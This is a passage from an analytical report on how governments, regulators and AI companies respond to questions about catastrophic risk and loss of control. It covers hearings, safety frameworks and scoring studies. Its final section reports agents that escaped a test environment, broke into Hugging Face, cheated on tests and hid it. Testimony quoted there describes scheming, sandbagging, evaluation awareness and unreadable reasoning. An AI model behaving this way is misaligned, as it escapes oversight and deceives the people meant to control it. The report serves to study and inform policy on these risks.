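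The written answers that mention loss of control by name, from Dan Jarvis on 25 February and Narayan on 5 March, were mostly on topic but lacked a definition. By March the alignment fund had grown from £15 million to as much as £27 million. Written answers may be more relevant because officials have days to draft them, while a minister in the Lords has to answer follow-up questions on the spot.

### Google's head of human rights

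In July 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry into whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from AI. Lord Alton, who chaired the hearings, raised extinction more than once. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (Alton, 2025), he said he had quoted warnings by Stephen Hawking and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton of existential threats.

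In December 2025 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had "a very hard job" separating "mundane issues" such as privacy and biased algorithms from the existential risks of future AI. The committee also heard from Google's global head of human rights, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, and a Microsoft witness who ran a programme whose work included protecting elections and supporting law enforcement.

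Alexandria Walden of Google appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 21 January 2026. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), misprints the year in its header. Baroness Lawrence asked about bias in training data, and then what would happen "if an AI decided to go rogue". Walden described executive oversight of risks before a launch, monitoring afterwards, and a process for learning from problems. A review before launch might catch a dangerous model whatever its users intended, so she didn't answer a question about catastrophe with content moderation. But her answer could apply to nearly any fault in any product, and she didn't say what Google would do about a rogue AI.

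Tom Gordon, a Liberal Democrat MP, reminded her that the head of Google DeepMind had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Many constituents had emailed him about this risk. He asked how Google was managing risks "such as human extinction", and who should be responsible if the developers weren't.

Walden returned to the governance process, then referred the committee to a Google paper on AGI and to other papers on the company's framework for severe risks from its most advanced models. Those papers may contain a direct answer, but she didn't explain what was in them or say who was responsible. Votes in the Commons had interrupted the session twice and time was short, so nobody followed up, though Alton said the committee would like to write to Google about superintelligence.

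Walden could also miss the point of questions unrelated to catastrophe. Baroness Kennedy described a police force that had relied on an AI's account of trouble at a football match that never took place, and asked whom people could sue. Walden talked about SynthID, a hidden watermark that identifies images made by Google's AI. She also mentioned two more relevant measures, source links and the notice that Gemini, Google's chatbot, may make mistakes.

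When Peter Swallow, a Labour MP, returned to the case, she brought up SynthID again, and he had to explain that "we are not talking about images necessarily". A watermark on images could not have exposed an invented match in a written answer. The habit of offering the nearest available tool therefore extended beyond questions about extinction, at least in this session.

### Regulators without the power to refuse

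On 4 February the committee questioned officials from three regulators, but nobody asked them about extinction or loss of control. The session is still relevant to the ministers' answers, because ministers had been telling the Lords for the past month that existing regulators were dealing with AI.

Alton asked whether anything fell through the gaps between the regulators. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied, "Nothing immediately springs to mind", but then mentioned chatbots and image generators at the edge of his remit. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), suggests a much bigger gap. The table applies the officials' descriptions of their powers to the hypothetical agent from earlier, which copied itself to an outside server while trying to cut a firm's computing bill.

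| Regulator | What its relevant powers cover | Could it act on the escaped agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Platforms where users share material, search services and pornography sites | Only if the agent's activity led to illegal or harmful content on one of these services |
| Information Commissioner's Office | The processing of personal data | Only if the agent handled personal data |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination by employers and service providers, and the human rights duties of public bodies | Only if somebody suffered discrimination or a public body was involved |

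Breeze said Ofcom valued its contact with AISI because "we do not have powers into that upstream layer", meaning the models themselves. Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether any of the three regulators could approve or reject a new AI product before its release. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the equality commission said it could not. William Malcolm of the information office said organisations had to consult it about high-risk uses of personal data, but that it had no veto.

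Their resources also differ. Ofcom has around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, while Stephenson's commission has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012.

These three are part of a larger system. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of them dedicated to it. If a member had asked these officials about loss of control, an honest reply would have been that the law doesn't make it their job. When a minister answers a question about superintelligence by citing the existing regulators, those regulators have little to add.

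### Meta and Microsoft on extinction

Alton opened the session of 25 February with Hinton's warning that AI poses "an existential risk to humanity". He then asked whether current regulation could cope with emerging harms, including some he had just mentioned. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft praised Britain for starting with AI-generated child abuse material. Alton's question was so broad that it would be unfair to say she answered a different one.

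Later, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records, Lord Rook announced a move into "a slightly more apocalyptic zone". He asked how the companies were managing risks to human rights "such as human extinction, for instance". ("For instance?" said Chakrabarti.)

Rob Sherman of Meta began by arguing that AGI would not arrive overnight. Because the technology improves a little at a time, he said, there would be time to understand the risks and build safeguards. This is a direct reply, and it could be right. But it depends on the warning signs being visible, and a system that behaves well only while people are testing it would not show them.

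Sherman then cited the framework Meta uses to test its models, giving chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity as examples. These are mainly dangers of misuse. He called the risks Rook had described extreme but "also remote", and said companies had to think about more immediate ones too.

Badanes came closer to addressing the question. She thought extinction improbable, but said that Microsoft's framework covered "advanced autonomy, and loss of human control" as well as weapons and cyber operations. Neither Sherman nor Walden had named loss of control. Microsoft tested for these risks and consulted outside experts. She didn't say, and nobody asked, what the tests had found or what Microsoft would do with a model that failed them.

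Alton pressed them on what more governments could do together, mentioning that some members had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. Badanes suggested learning from the control of nuclear technology and from aviation, where aircraft can cross several countries under shared safety standards. Sherman said Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, did not think the danger would come from current models. Sherman also praised AISI for developing tests that would allow someone to reduce a model's risks or "withdraw the model".

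His example of international testing was an exercise on Llama, a Meta model that anyone could download. Earlier in the session, Sherman had recommended such open models as a "glass box" because outsiders can inspect them. However, Meta can't withdraw the copies people already have.

At the end, Sir Desmond Swayne asked each witness for two recommendations. Badanes recommended compatible rules across countries on high-capability systems, and watermarks and labels that show where content came from. The discussion had turned to human extinction a few minutes earlier, but watermarks were within the scope of Swayne's question because he had asked about the report as a whole.

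### The minister nobody asked

Narayan, the minister whose department would propose a law, gave evidence straight afterwards. The committee had put the extinction question to a privacy officer and a human rights specialist. No member asked Narayan about extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, according to the second transcript from that day, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

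Rook instead asked Narayan how international co-operation had developed since the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Narayan said the conversation had moved from "very long-term questions" towards harms people experience now, such as threats to children and violence against women and girls. He called this "a very helpful shift". He said Bletchley had been "a very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people, whereas 250,000 had attended the recent summit in India.

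Narayan changed the subject openly and gave his reasons, so this wasn't substitution. His explanation of why present harms come up so often in these answers is probably the clearest a British minister has offered. He also cited AISI and the alignment fund as part of Britain's contribution, and Jarvis's answer about the risk register has the same date, so the government had not dropped the longer-term questions.

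Chakrabarti asked Narayan whether he saw a gap in the regulation of AI. He said yes, and named the chatbots that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the government had fully analysed the gaps. Narayan went back to online safety. "You found one gap and identified it", Onwurah said, and asked for other examples. Narayan offered to "park" online safety and described regular reviews and conversations with the public, but named no second gap. He admitted that he had not seen any single analysis of the gaps across AI.

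He started from harms that people were already experiencing and asked whether the law covered them. This works well for chatbots, because bereaved parents can tell a minister what went wrong online. But it can't be used to find a danger that hasn't yet hurt anybody, and waiting for complaints would be dangerous if the risk is a severe loss of control.

Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan replied that "it is much more similar to, say, the internet". He defended a combination of testing by AISI before release, with the companies' co-operation, and laws that apply afterwards. If AI is like the internet, a government can usually correct its mistakes as it goes along. But several official definitions of loss of control describe something that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse, and medicines are the better comparison for a danger of that kind.

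Onwurah came closest to asking about the most dangerous systems. She noted that AISI's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and asked whether Narayan was confident that Britain could cope with frontier AI. He said it would be complacent to claim he was "deeply confident", but that AISI's expertise gave him some assurance. He saw no reason so far to give the institute legal powers. A vote in the Lords then ended the session with two questions left, which he agreed to answer by letter.

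### What the committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report's summary concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and facial recognition in public places.

On regulation, the Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected much of what ministers had told Parliament. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), points out that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. It adds that AISI has no statutory power and that developers deal with it voluntarily. The committee called for an AI Bill with heavier duties for riskier systems and a single independent regulator able to punish wrongdoing. It also wanted to ban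 some uses, possibly including subliminal techniques, and require prior approval for others.

Developers would have to carry out due diligence too, instead of leaving responsibility to the organisations that use their models. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations in all.

Prior approval is the recommendation most relevant to loss of control, because a regulator could refuse a dangerous model even if nobody planned to misuse it. However, the committee would apply the requirement to systems with a high risk of causing human rights harms. Human extinction would presumably qualify, but the regulator would first have to accept that a particular model might escape control, and it would need to be given the means to assess that risk.

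## What do companies write when governments ask about catastrophic risk?

A regulator deciding whether a model might escape control would need evidence, and governments have so far got much of theirs from documents the companies write about themselves. These documents are a fairer test of the companies than testimony, because an executive who answers in writing has time to think and can ask the engineers, and so has less excuse for missing the point.

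### Nine questions before the Bletchley summit

In September 2023 Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading AI developers to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. Six companies published replies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

The request covered nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide published the same day, describes good practice in each. Some areas concerned the developer's own decisions, such as setting limits in advance on how dangerous a model may become, testing it, and protecting its weights from theft. Others covered research, training data, sharing information with governments, and reporting flaws. The remaining two, labeling AI-generated material and preventing misuse, were largely about content moderation.

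None of the nine headings mentioned loss of control, although the government had named it as one of the summit's main subjects, along with misuse and societal harms. It came up later, in the guide's advice that developers test their models for "controllability issues", meaning a tendency to use their abilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. The guide's example was a model that could copy itself and run on other computers. A company could therefore do as the government had asked by sending a page about watermarks, but it had to decide for itself where to discuss loss of control.

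In its section on research, OpenAI (2023) wrote that its methods for aligning models rely on people being able to supervise them, and that these methods "will not work for superintelligence". It had set up a team called Superalignment to solve the problem within four years, and planned to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023.

OpenAI also described a test that the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, ran before GPT-4's release to see whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. Early versions did this poorly, and the testers thought GPT-4 was unlikely to manage it. The research and the test both concern what a model might do regardless of what its users intend, so OpenAI's reply addressed the question directly. The reply also mentioned refusals, abuse monitoring and the removal of hate speech from training data, but mostly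 under headings where they were relevant.

OpenAI said its new Preparedness team would deal with severe risks from "potential misuse", but included autonomous replication in the list of risks the team would track. A model that copies itself without instructions isn't being misused. The confusion did no harm here, because OpenAI planned to measure the risk anyway, but it shows how easily a company can classify loss of control as misuse.

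In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares judged that Anthropic did as well as OpenAI or slightly better, and that the other companies did worse. He considered none of the policies close to adequate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI that is smarter than people, so its judgment was bound to be strict. Matthew Gray, who helped Soares and read the replies more closely, found that companies had changed the subject in some places.

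Gray found that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes. He thought the company mainly wanted to keep its servers secure and comply with the law. If he was right, Microsoft's reply belongs in the "another subject" class when judged as an answer about catastrophe. However, security was one of the nine areas, and the headings didn't require anyone to use the word "catastrophe".

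Google DeepMind's reply was mixed. On monitoring misuse, the company discussed AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. Gray expected to read how DeepMind checked whether anyone was designing harmful proteins, but the company described using the logs to add up the benefits to researchers, substituting benefits for a safety measure. Elsewhere in the reply, DeepMind did raise the possibility of a model that helps someone "assemble a bioweapon", and of one that shows "misaligned or biassed behaviour".

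Soares at first ranked Microsoft above DeepMind because he thought DeepMind's remarks about bias were a diversion. He changed his mind after Gray argued that DeepMind was only citing its track record. Judgments about who is dodging the question depend a good deal on the reader, since even two people with such similar views can disagree.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues tried to assess the six replies more systematically. A group of 15 researchers compared them with the 42 practices in the government's guide, giving two points where a company met a practice, one where it might have, and none where it did not. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82% of available points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

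Microsoft, which on Gray's reading never mentioned a catastrophe, scored slightly higher than OpenAI, which had said that its own methods would fail on superintelligence. The scores correctly reflect what the reviewers measured, which was how much of the guide each company had covered. The guide grouped tests of controllability with tests for dangerous capabilities, societal harms and security in a single practice, so a company could say very little about loss of control and still score well.

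All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, so the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too vaguely. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data, apparently because it mistook a question about datasets in general for one about its users' data, which suggests that companies can answer the wrong question by accident even on topics unrelated to catastrophe.

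### OpenAI and the senators

Six weeks after the British replies, OpenAI addressed catastrophic risk again, in a statement to a Senate AI Insight Forum in Washington on 6 December. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) focuses on that risk and lists his team's four priorities: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The team also had a separate project to look for dangers that nobody had thought of yet.

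Model autonomy is the item that bears on loss of control, and Mądry planned to measure it, forecast its growth and set thresholds that would trigger changes in how OpenAI builds and releases models. He mentioned bias, hallucination and misuse in one sentence near the end, as other parts of the company's safety work. The reply was direct, but it was mostly a list of intentions. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would contain the thresholds, so senators could not learn from the statement what autonomy score would make the company stop.

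The next exchange began on 22 July 2024, when five senators led by Brian Schatz, worried by press reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices, sent Altman 12 questions. They asked about whistleblowers, theft of models, testing by independent experts, and whether US agencies could examine the next model before its release (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They also asked what "patterns of misuse and safety risks" OpenAI had seen in released models. None of the 12 questions mentioned loss of control, superintelligence or extinction.

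The senators' first question, about the 20% of computing power, came closest to catastrophic risk. OpenAI had promised the British government a fifth of the computing power it had secured by a certain date, specifically for aligning superintelligence. The senators asked whether it would devote 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". That commitment sounds bigger because it has no cut-off date, but its purpose is much looser. A company could honestly count research on better content filters as research on AI safety, so the wording allowed OpenAI to answer about content moderation instead of superintelligence.

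Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. A follow-up letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), dated 8 August, quotes parts of his reply. In them, Kwon said that OpenAI had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" for staff with concerns, that its handbook now prohibited retaliation against them, and that it had cancelled the agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company. These passages directly answer the senators' questions about whistleblowers. They also matter for catastrophic risk, if only because employees are likely to know about a dangerous model before anyone else.

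In 2023, OpenAI told the British government that a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft approved the release of models "above a certain capability threshold", and that it had learned valuable lessons from the board's review of GPT-4. Warren's August letter also asked, "What is that threshold?" It cited press reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board approved the model. Microsoft first denied the test and later admitted it. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the test in its reply to the British government, though knowing about it would have helped a reader judge the answer.

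Some official questionnaires give companies little reason to discuss any particular risk. Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary OECD scheme, AI companies publish accounts of how they manage risks. One question in OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is how the company identifies "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse". OpenAI's answer describes methods, including assessments at each stage of development and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its flaws.

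*Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the framework's second version, from May 2026, still has no question about which risks companies face or which measure addresses which risk. A company could complete the whole form without naming any of its risks, which would leave nothing to compare its measures with and so no basis for accusing it of substitution.

### Counting what usage policies forbid

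*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is the study most likely to persuade a reader that AI companies treat danger as a matter of content. It examines, line by line, eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, grouped into 13 sets. It sorts the risks by hand into 314 kinds.

Of these, 79 concerned content safety, such as hate speech, sexual material and self-harm. All 13 sets of company policies covered harassment and 12 covered child sexual abuse material, but only six discussed the "autonomous unsafe operation of systems".

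The researchers chose the documents in which companies tell customers what they may not do, because these are the easiest to compare with legal prohibitions. They left out the policies companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, which is where one would expect a company to discuss catastrophe. Terms of service govern what customers do, so there would be little point in using them to forbid a model to copy itself to another server.

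Even six probably overstates how many companies had loss of control in mind. The study classifies "autonomous unsafe operation" as operational misuse and relates it to putting a model in charge of another system without a human check. An example would be a customer who lets a chatbot run a power station.

The study is a good record of how detailed companies' rules for users had become by 2024. It can't show that they had nothing to say about catastrophe, because OpenAI, whose usage policies are in the sample, had by then written to the British government about superintelligence.

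### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks, which *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* left out, have since become common. A framework is a developer's published plan for testing its strongest models for severe risks and deciding what to do about the results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Laws in California and the EU now refer to these plans, so these voluntary statements are becoming more like formal replies to government.

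*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 plans against 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each plan received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, depending on how clearly and firmly the company had committed itself. Saying that the company "may consider" something earned less than promising to do it. One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

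The scores were low. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, came last with 8%. A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The separate scores for different kinds of protection are more useful here. On safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, every company scored at least 10%, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40%. For loss of control, Stelling and colleagues looked for "assurance processes", which are ways to produce positive evidence that a model is safe even if filters and other safeguards are not enough. The median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest at 30%, nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less, and those that addressed the problem mostly described research they hoped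 to do.

This is perhaps the best numerical evidence that companies offer more against misuse than against loss of control. However, it leaves out security measures, which were scored separately, with scores ranging from 0% to 74%. Some of these are also relevant to loss of control, because controls that stop a thief from taking a model's weights may also stop the model from sending them out.

The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight either. The researchers chose an aspirational standard, and they worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42, an Emirati firm that came third among the 12 companies, write its plan. Results also vary widely between assessors. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but they scored 5% and 20% on another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, because it considered more than the frameworks. Some plans have also changed since the study, and Anthropic replaced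 its plan in February 2026.

A company can give a direct answer, whether sensible or reckless, by openly leaving loss of control out of its framework. Cohere excluded autonomy and self-replication on the grounds that studies of how likely these dangers are, and whether they would lead to real harm, lack "methodological maturity".

The first version of Meta's framework, published in early 2025, defined catastrophic outcomes in only two areas: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, Meta's Rob Sherman gave British parliamentarians these areas as examples of what the company tests for, but they may have been the complete list.

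### How xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle loss of control

xAI's framework, which the company finalised in August 2025, has unusually detailed passages on misuse. It breaks down the use of AI to design a biological or chemical weapon into five concrete steps, so that the company can identify the critical ones. Stelling and colleagues found nothing as specific in any other framework. xAI also puts a number on the harm it wants to prevent, which is more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

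xAI calls loss of control "one of the most salient risks of AI within the public consciousness", but does not say there whether it shares the public's concern. The company sets no limit on how much of this risk it would accept. Its limit on misuse counts only deaths and damage from weapons and terrorism, so a reader could not use it to tell whether xAI had broken its own rules if one of its models copied itself to an outside server.

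xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is material and unjustifiable, but the word "may" leaves the decision to the company. xAI scored 5% on its measures to reduce risks of all kinds, the lowest of the 12.

A draft of the framework had contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of its hacking ability, and in August the company published the final framework without the thresholds. The timing looks bad, although it doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. In the terms used earlier, xAI names loss of control, but its answer is close to misuse only.

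Even when a company attaches a measurement to the risk, the reader still has to ask whether it measures the right thing. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for AI that improves itself. A system would cross it by producing a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, if this pace lasted for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its model o1 to its successor o3. If that step took ten months at the 2024 pace, the threshold would be two months.

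This threshold is admirably specific, and outsiders with access to the data could check it. But it measures speed, which is only indirectly connected to loss of control. A system could cross the threshold while following every instruction, and a slower system could sabotage the people supervising it, so the threshold is a poor test of whether a particular model would escape. It is still a reasonable warning sign, because people have less time to notice that something has gone wrong if AI research speeds up fivefold.

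OpenAI tracks several other abilities closer to the risk, including replicating without help, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do during a test. It also lists conditions that would show a misaligned model to be safe enough, such as the model being unable to carry out severely harmful tasks on its own. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the top mark for these conditions, 50%, but considered them goals for a model's behaviour rather than measurable thresholds.

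Google DeepMind has gone furthest in separating misalignment from misuse. Its framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and has separate levels for misalignment. These depend on instrumental reasoning, which is roughly a model's ability to work out that an intermediate step, such as getting round its overseers, would help it reach a goal. They test whether a model can reason this way without the company being able to monitor it. This is a test for loss of control because the result doesn't depend on what any user wants.

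DeepMind has so far tied few commitments to its instrumental reasoning levels. It calls them "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and for that reason gives no criteria for how much misalignment risk it would accept. It has no safeguard yet for models that reach the second level, but says it is actively researching approaches. That shouldn't earn it much credit, though readers of the framework at least know which problem remains unsolved.

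| Company | Misuse or severe harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Named, with no limit on the risk |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Several abilities tracked, with a numerical threshold for self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", which the company doesn't define | Separate levels for misalignment, for illustration only |

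Since that assessment, OpenAI has published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit the new laws in California and the EU. According to the framework, OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only inside the company, where the danger is that a model might get around oversight.

OpenAI's requests to lawmakers are less detailed on loss of control than on other subjects. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI called for international standards on "preserving human control" and on when development should slow or stop. The same statement supports four California bills, on independent safety assessments, the people who audit AI, young people, and AI-enabled biological threats. The bills on assessments and auditors might cover loss of control, but it is not the stated subject of any of the four.

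### What two hundred large companies leave out

The largest of the counting studies covers far more than AI developers. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest companies by stock market value in December 2025, plus 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for any passage where a company recognised one of 24 AI risks. A language model made the first classifications, and people checked every one. The researchers also emailed the companies to invite corrections, and 16 responded.

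Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none. The table shows how often companies acknowledged some of the risks that matter most here.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
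| Toxic content | 9% | 1.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |

In these figures, companies rarely mention toxic content either, which doesn't fit the idea that they talk about content to avoid talking about catastrophe. Discrimination is the most common category. The second combines weapons of mass destruction with ordinary hacking, which almost any firm with a computer network has reason to worry about. A bank that mentions AI-written malware in its annual report would count towards the 35%.

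Most of these companies only use AI and would not be expected to have a position on misalignment. The figures for the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 are more informative. Eleven (85%) acknowledged discrimination, and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. The sample includes only publicly listed companies, so it leaves out several of the most important developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Since OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores for their frameworks, the 15% may well understate how often leading developers discuss misalignment.

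Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' documents with the views of 272 experts on AI risks. The risks the experts judged most severe were no more likely to appear in the documents than the others. The correlation was −0.16, with a margin of error wide enough to include a moderate relationship in either direction. But companies acknowledged a risk more often when the experts thought the companies' own sector was vulnerable to it.

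If a document doesn't mention a risk, an investor or official who relies on it will learn nothing about that risk, which is a real problem if the company is building the system in question. The omission doesn't show that the company is ignoring the danger, since it may be dealing with it in private. It also doesn't show that the company dodged a question, because the company was free to choose the subject of most of these documents.

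In 2022 Anthropic described open-ended attacks on its own models, which can reveal dangers nobody was looking for. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from a paper that old whether the company still did this or had tried it and stopped. They decided to score only what was in the frameworks. A company that does careful work but writes little about it will therefore score lower than its work deserves.

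Counting commitments can just as easily give a company too much credit. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

Companies that answer a question about one risk with a measure for another are harder to count than companies that don't answer, because a reader has to know which risk each measure is meant to address. Saeri and colleagues planned to record this. They found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported doing something about AI risks, but so few said which risk the measure was for that the researchers dropped the plan. They recommend that reporting rules require companies to name the risk each measure addresses. A developer would then have to state what it relies on against loss of control, and readers could see the mismatch if it named a content filter.

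## Did the answers change after AI agents broke into outside systems?

Until the summer of 2026, executives could treat questions about an AI system escaping control as speculation. On 21 July, according to The Next Web, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, two of its models had broken out of a secure environment and agents running on them had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No user had asked for this, so the harm came from the AI systems rather than a malicious customer.

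A usage policy or a misuse filter does very little when an AI agent breaks into outside systems, and a company that cited one would look foolish to anyone who had read the news. If companies had been talking about content moderation because loss of control seemed far-fetched, they would probably have stopped by August.

### Letters to the companies

Members of Congress began writing letters within three weeks. On 10 August, Casar (2026), a Democratic representative from Texas, and colleagues urged the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of America's largest AI companies. House Democrats also wrote to Anthropic, which had by then disclosed break-ins by its own models. According to The Next Web, they asked why Anthropic's evaluation partner had failed to notice the break-ins, what the models had been trying to do, and how Claude came to make an unsuccessful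 attempt to obtain real money.

Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of the AI companies that OpenAI had "lost control of an AI model", and that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes. His wording made clear that he meant the risk of losing control of AI.

Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September. He wrote to Altman that Americans deserved the details of the Hugging Face break-in and of "other incidents of AI models going rogue". The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. ABC News reported both actions in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

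In an emailed response, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans called the incident an important moment for AI safety and a warning about increasingly capable systems. He said OpenAI had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report on what happened and "how we're strengthening our security and alignment practices".

This reply is direct but gives little detail. It accepts that the danger came from the models, and alignment and security are both measures that would matter even if every user meant well. A company that publishes its own account of an accident has partly answered Hawley, but the statement, as ABC News quoted it, didn't address Van Hollen's request that the government be able to check.

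### A hearing on rogue AI, without OpenAI

Hawley's subcommittee met on 30 September under the title "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined to appear. A refusal to attend isn't a reply, so it doesn't fit any of the five classes. But it meant senators discussed OpenAI's agents without being able to question the company's CEO.

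They heard the details instead from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He said the break-in was "just an offshoot" of that more ambitious effort.

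Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, told the senators that researchers were already seeing "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing some other goal. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and closer monitoring in training, testing and use. He also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable to people.

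Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months". A year earlier, researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason in a mixture that wasn't entirely English and that they couldn't fully understand. Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such a system. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet, and that training other models to translate seemed "very brittle". Both answers were direct, although an outside researcher can admit to having no solution more easily than a company can.

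Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, gave the broadest warning. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the chance that AI companies will have automated the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Kokotajlo said people would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would rely on AI-written explanations to know what was going on. The group of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand members, and he expected future groups to be hundreds of times larger.

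Kokotajlo's most awkward point for the companies was that the agents in the July incident had apparently gone through some alignment training and had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment evaluations. Many of the executives' earlier direct answers, including Altman's in 2023 and Jack Clark's in 2025, amounted to a promise to test. These answers addressed the right risk, but the July incident suggests that a good score is weaker evidence of safety than they implied. Kokotajlo expected the problem to get worse, because models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated.

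Kokotajlo also gave a less flattering account of the investigation that Evans had called extensive. He said there had been several groups of rogue agents, and at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR could investigate only one of these incidents, and OpenAI gave it six days on the premises. Kokotajlo compared this to letting an inspector into Jurassic Park to look into one death while forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

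He asked Congress for much more transparency and for a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to, say, 10% would slow the race. Both proposals would apply regardless of what users intended.

### Where the discussion went next

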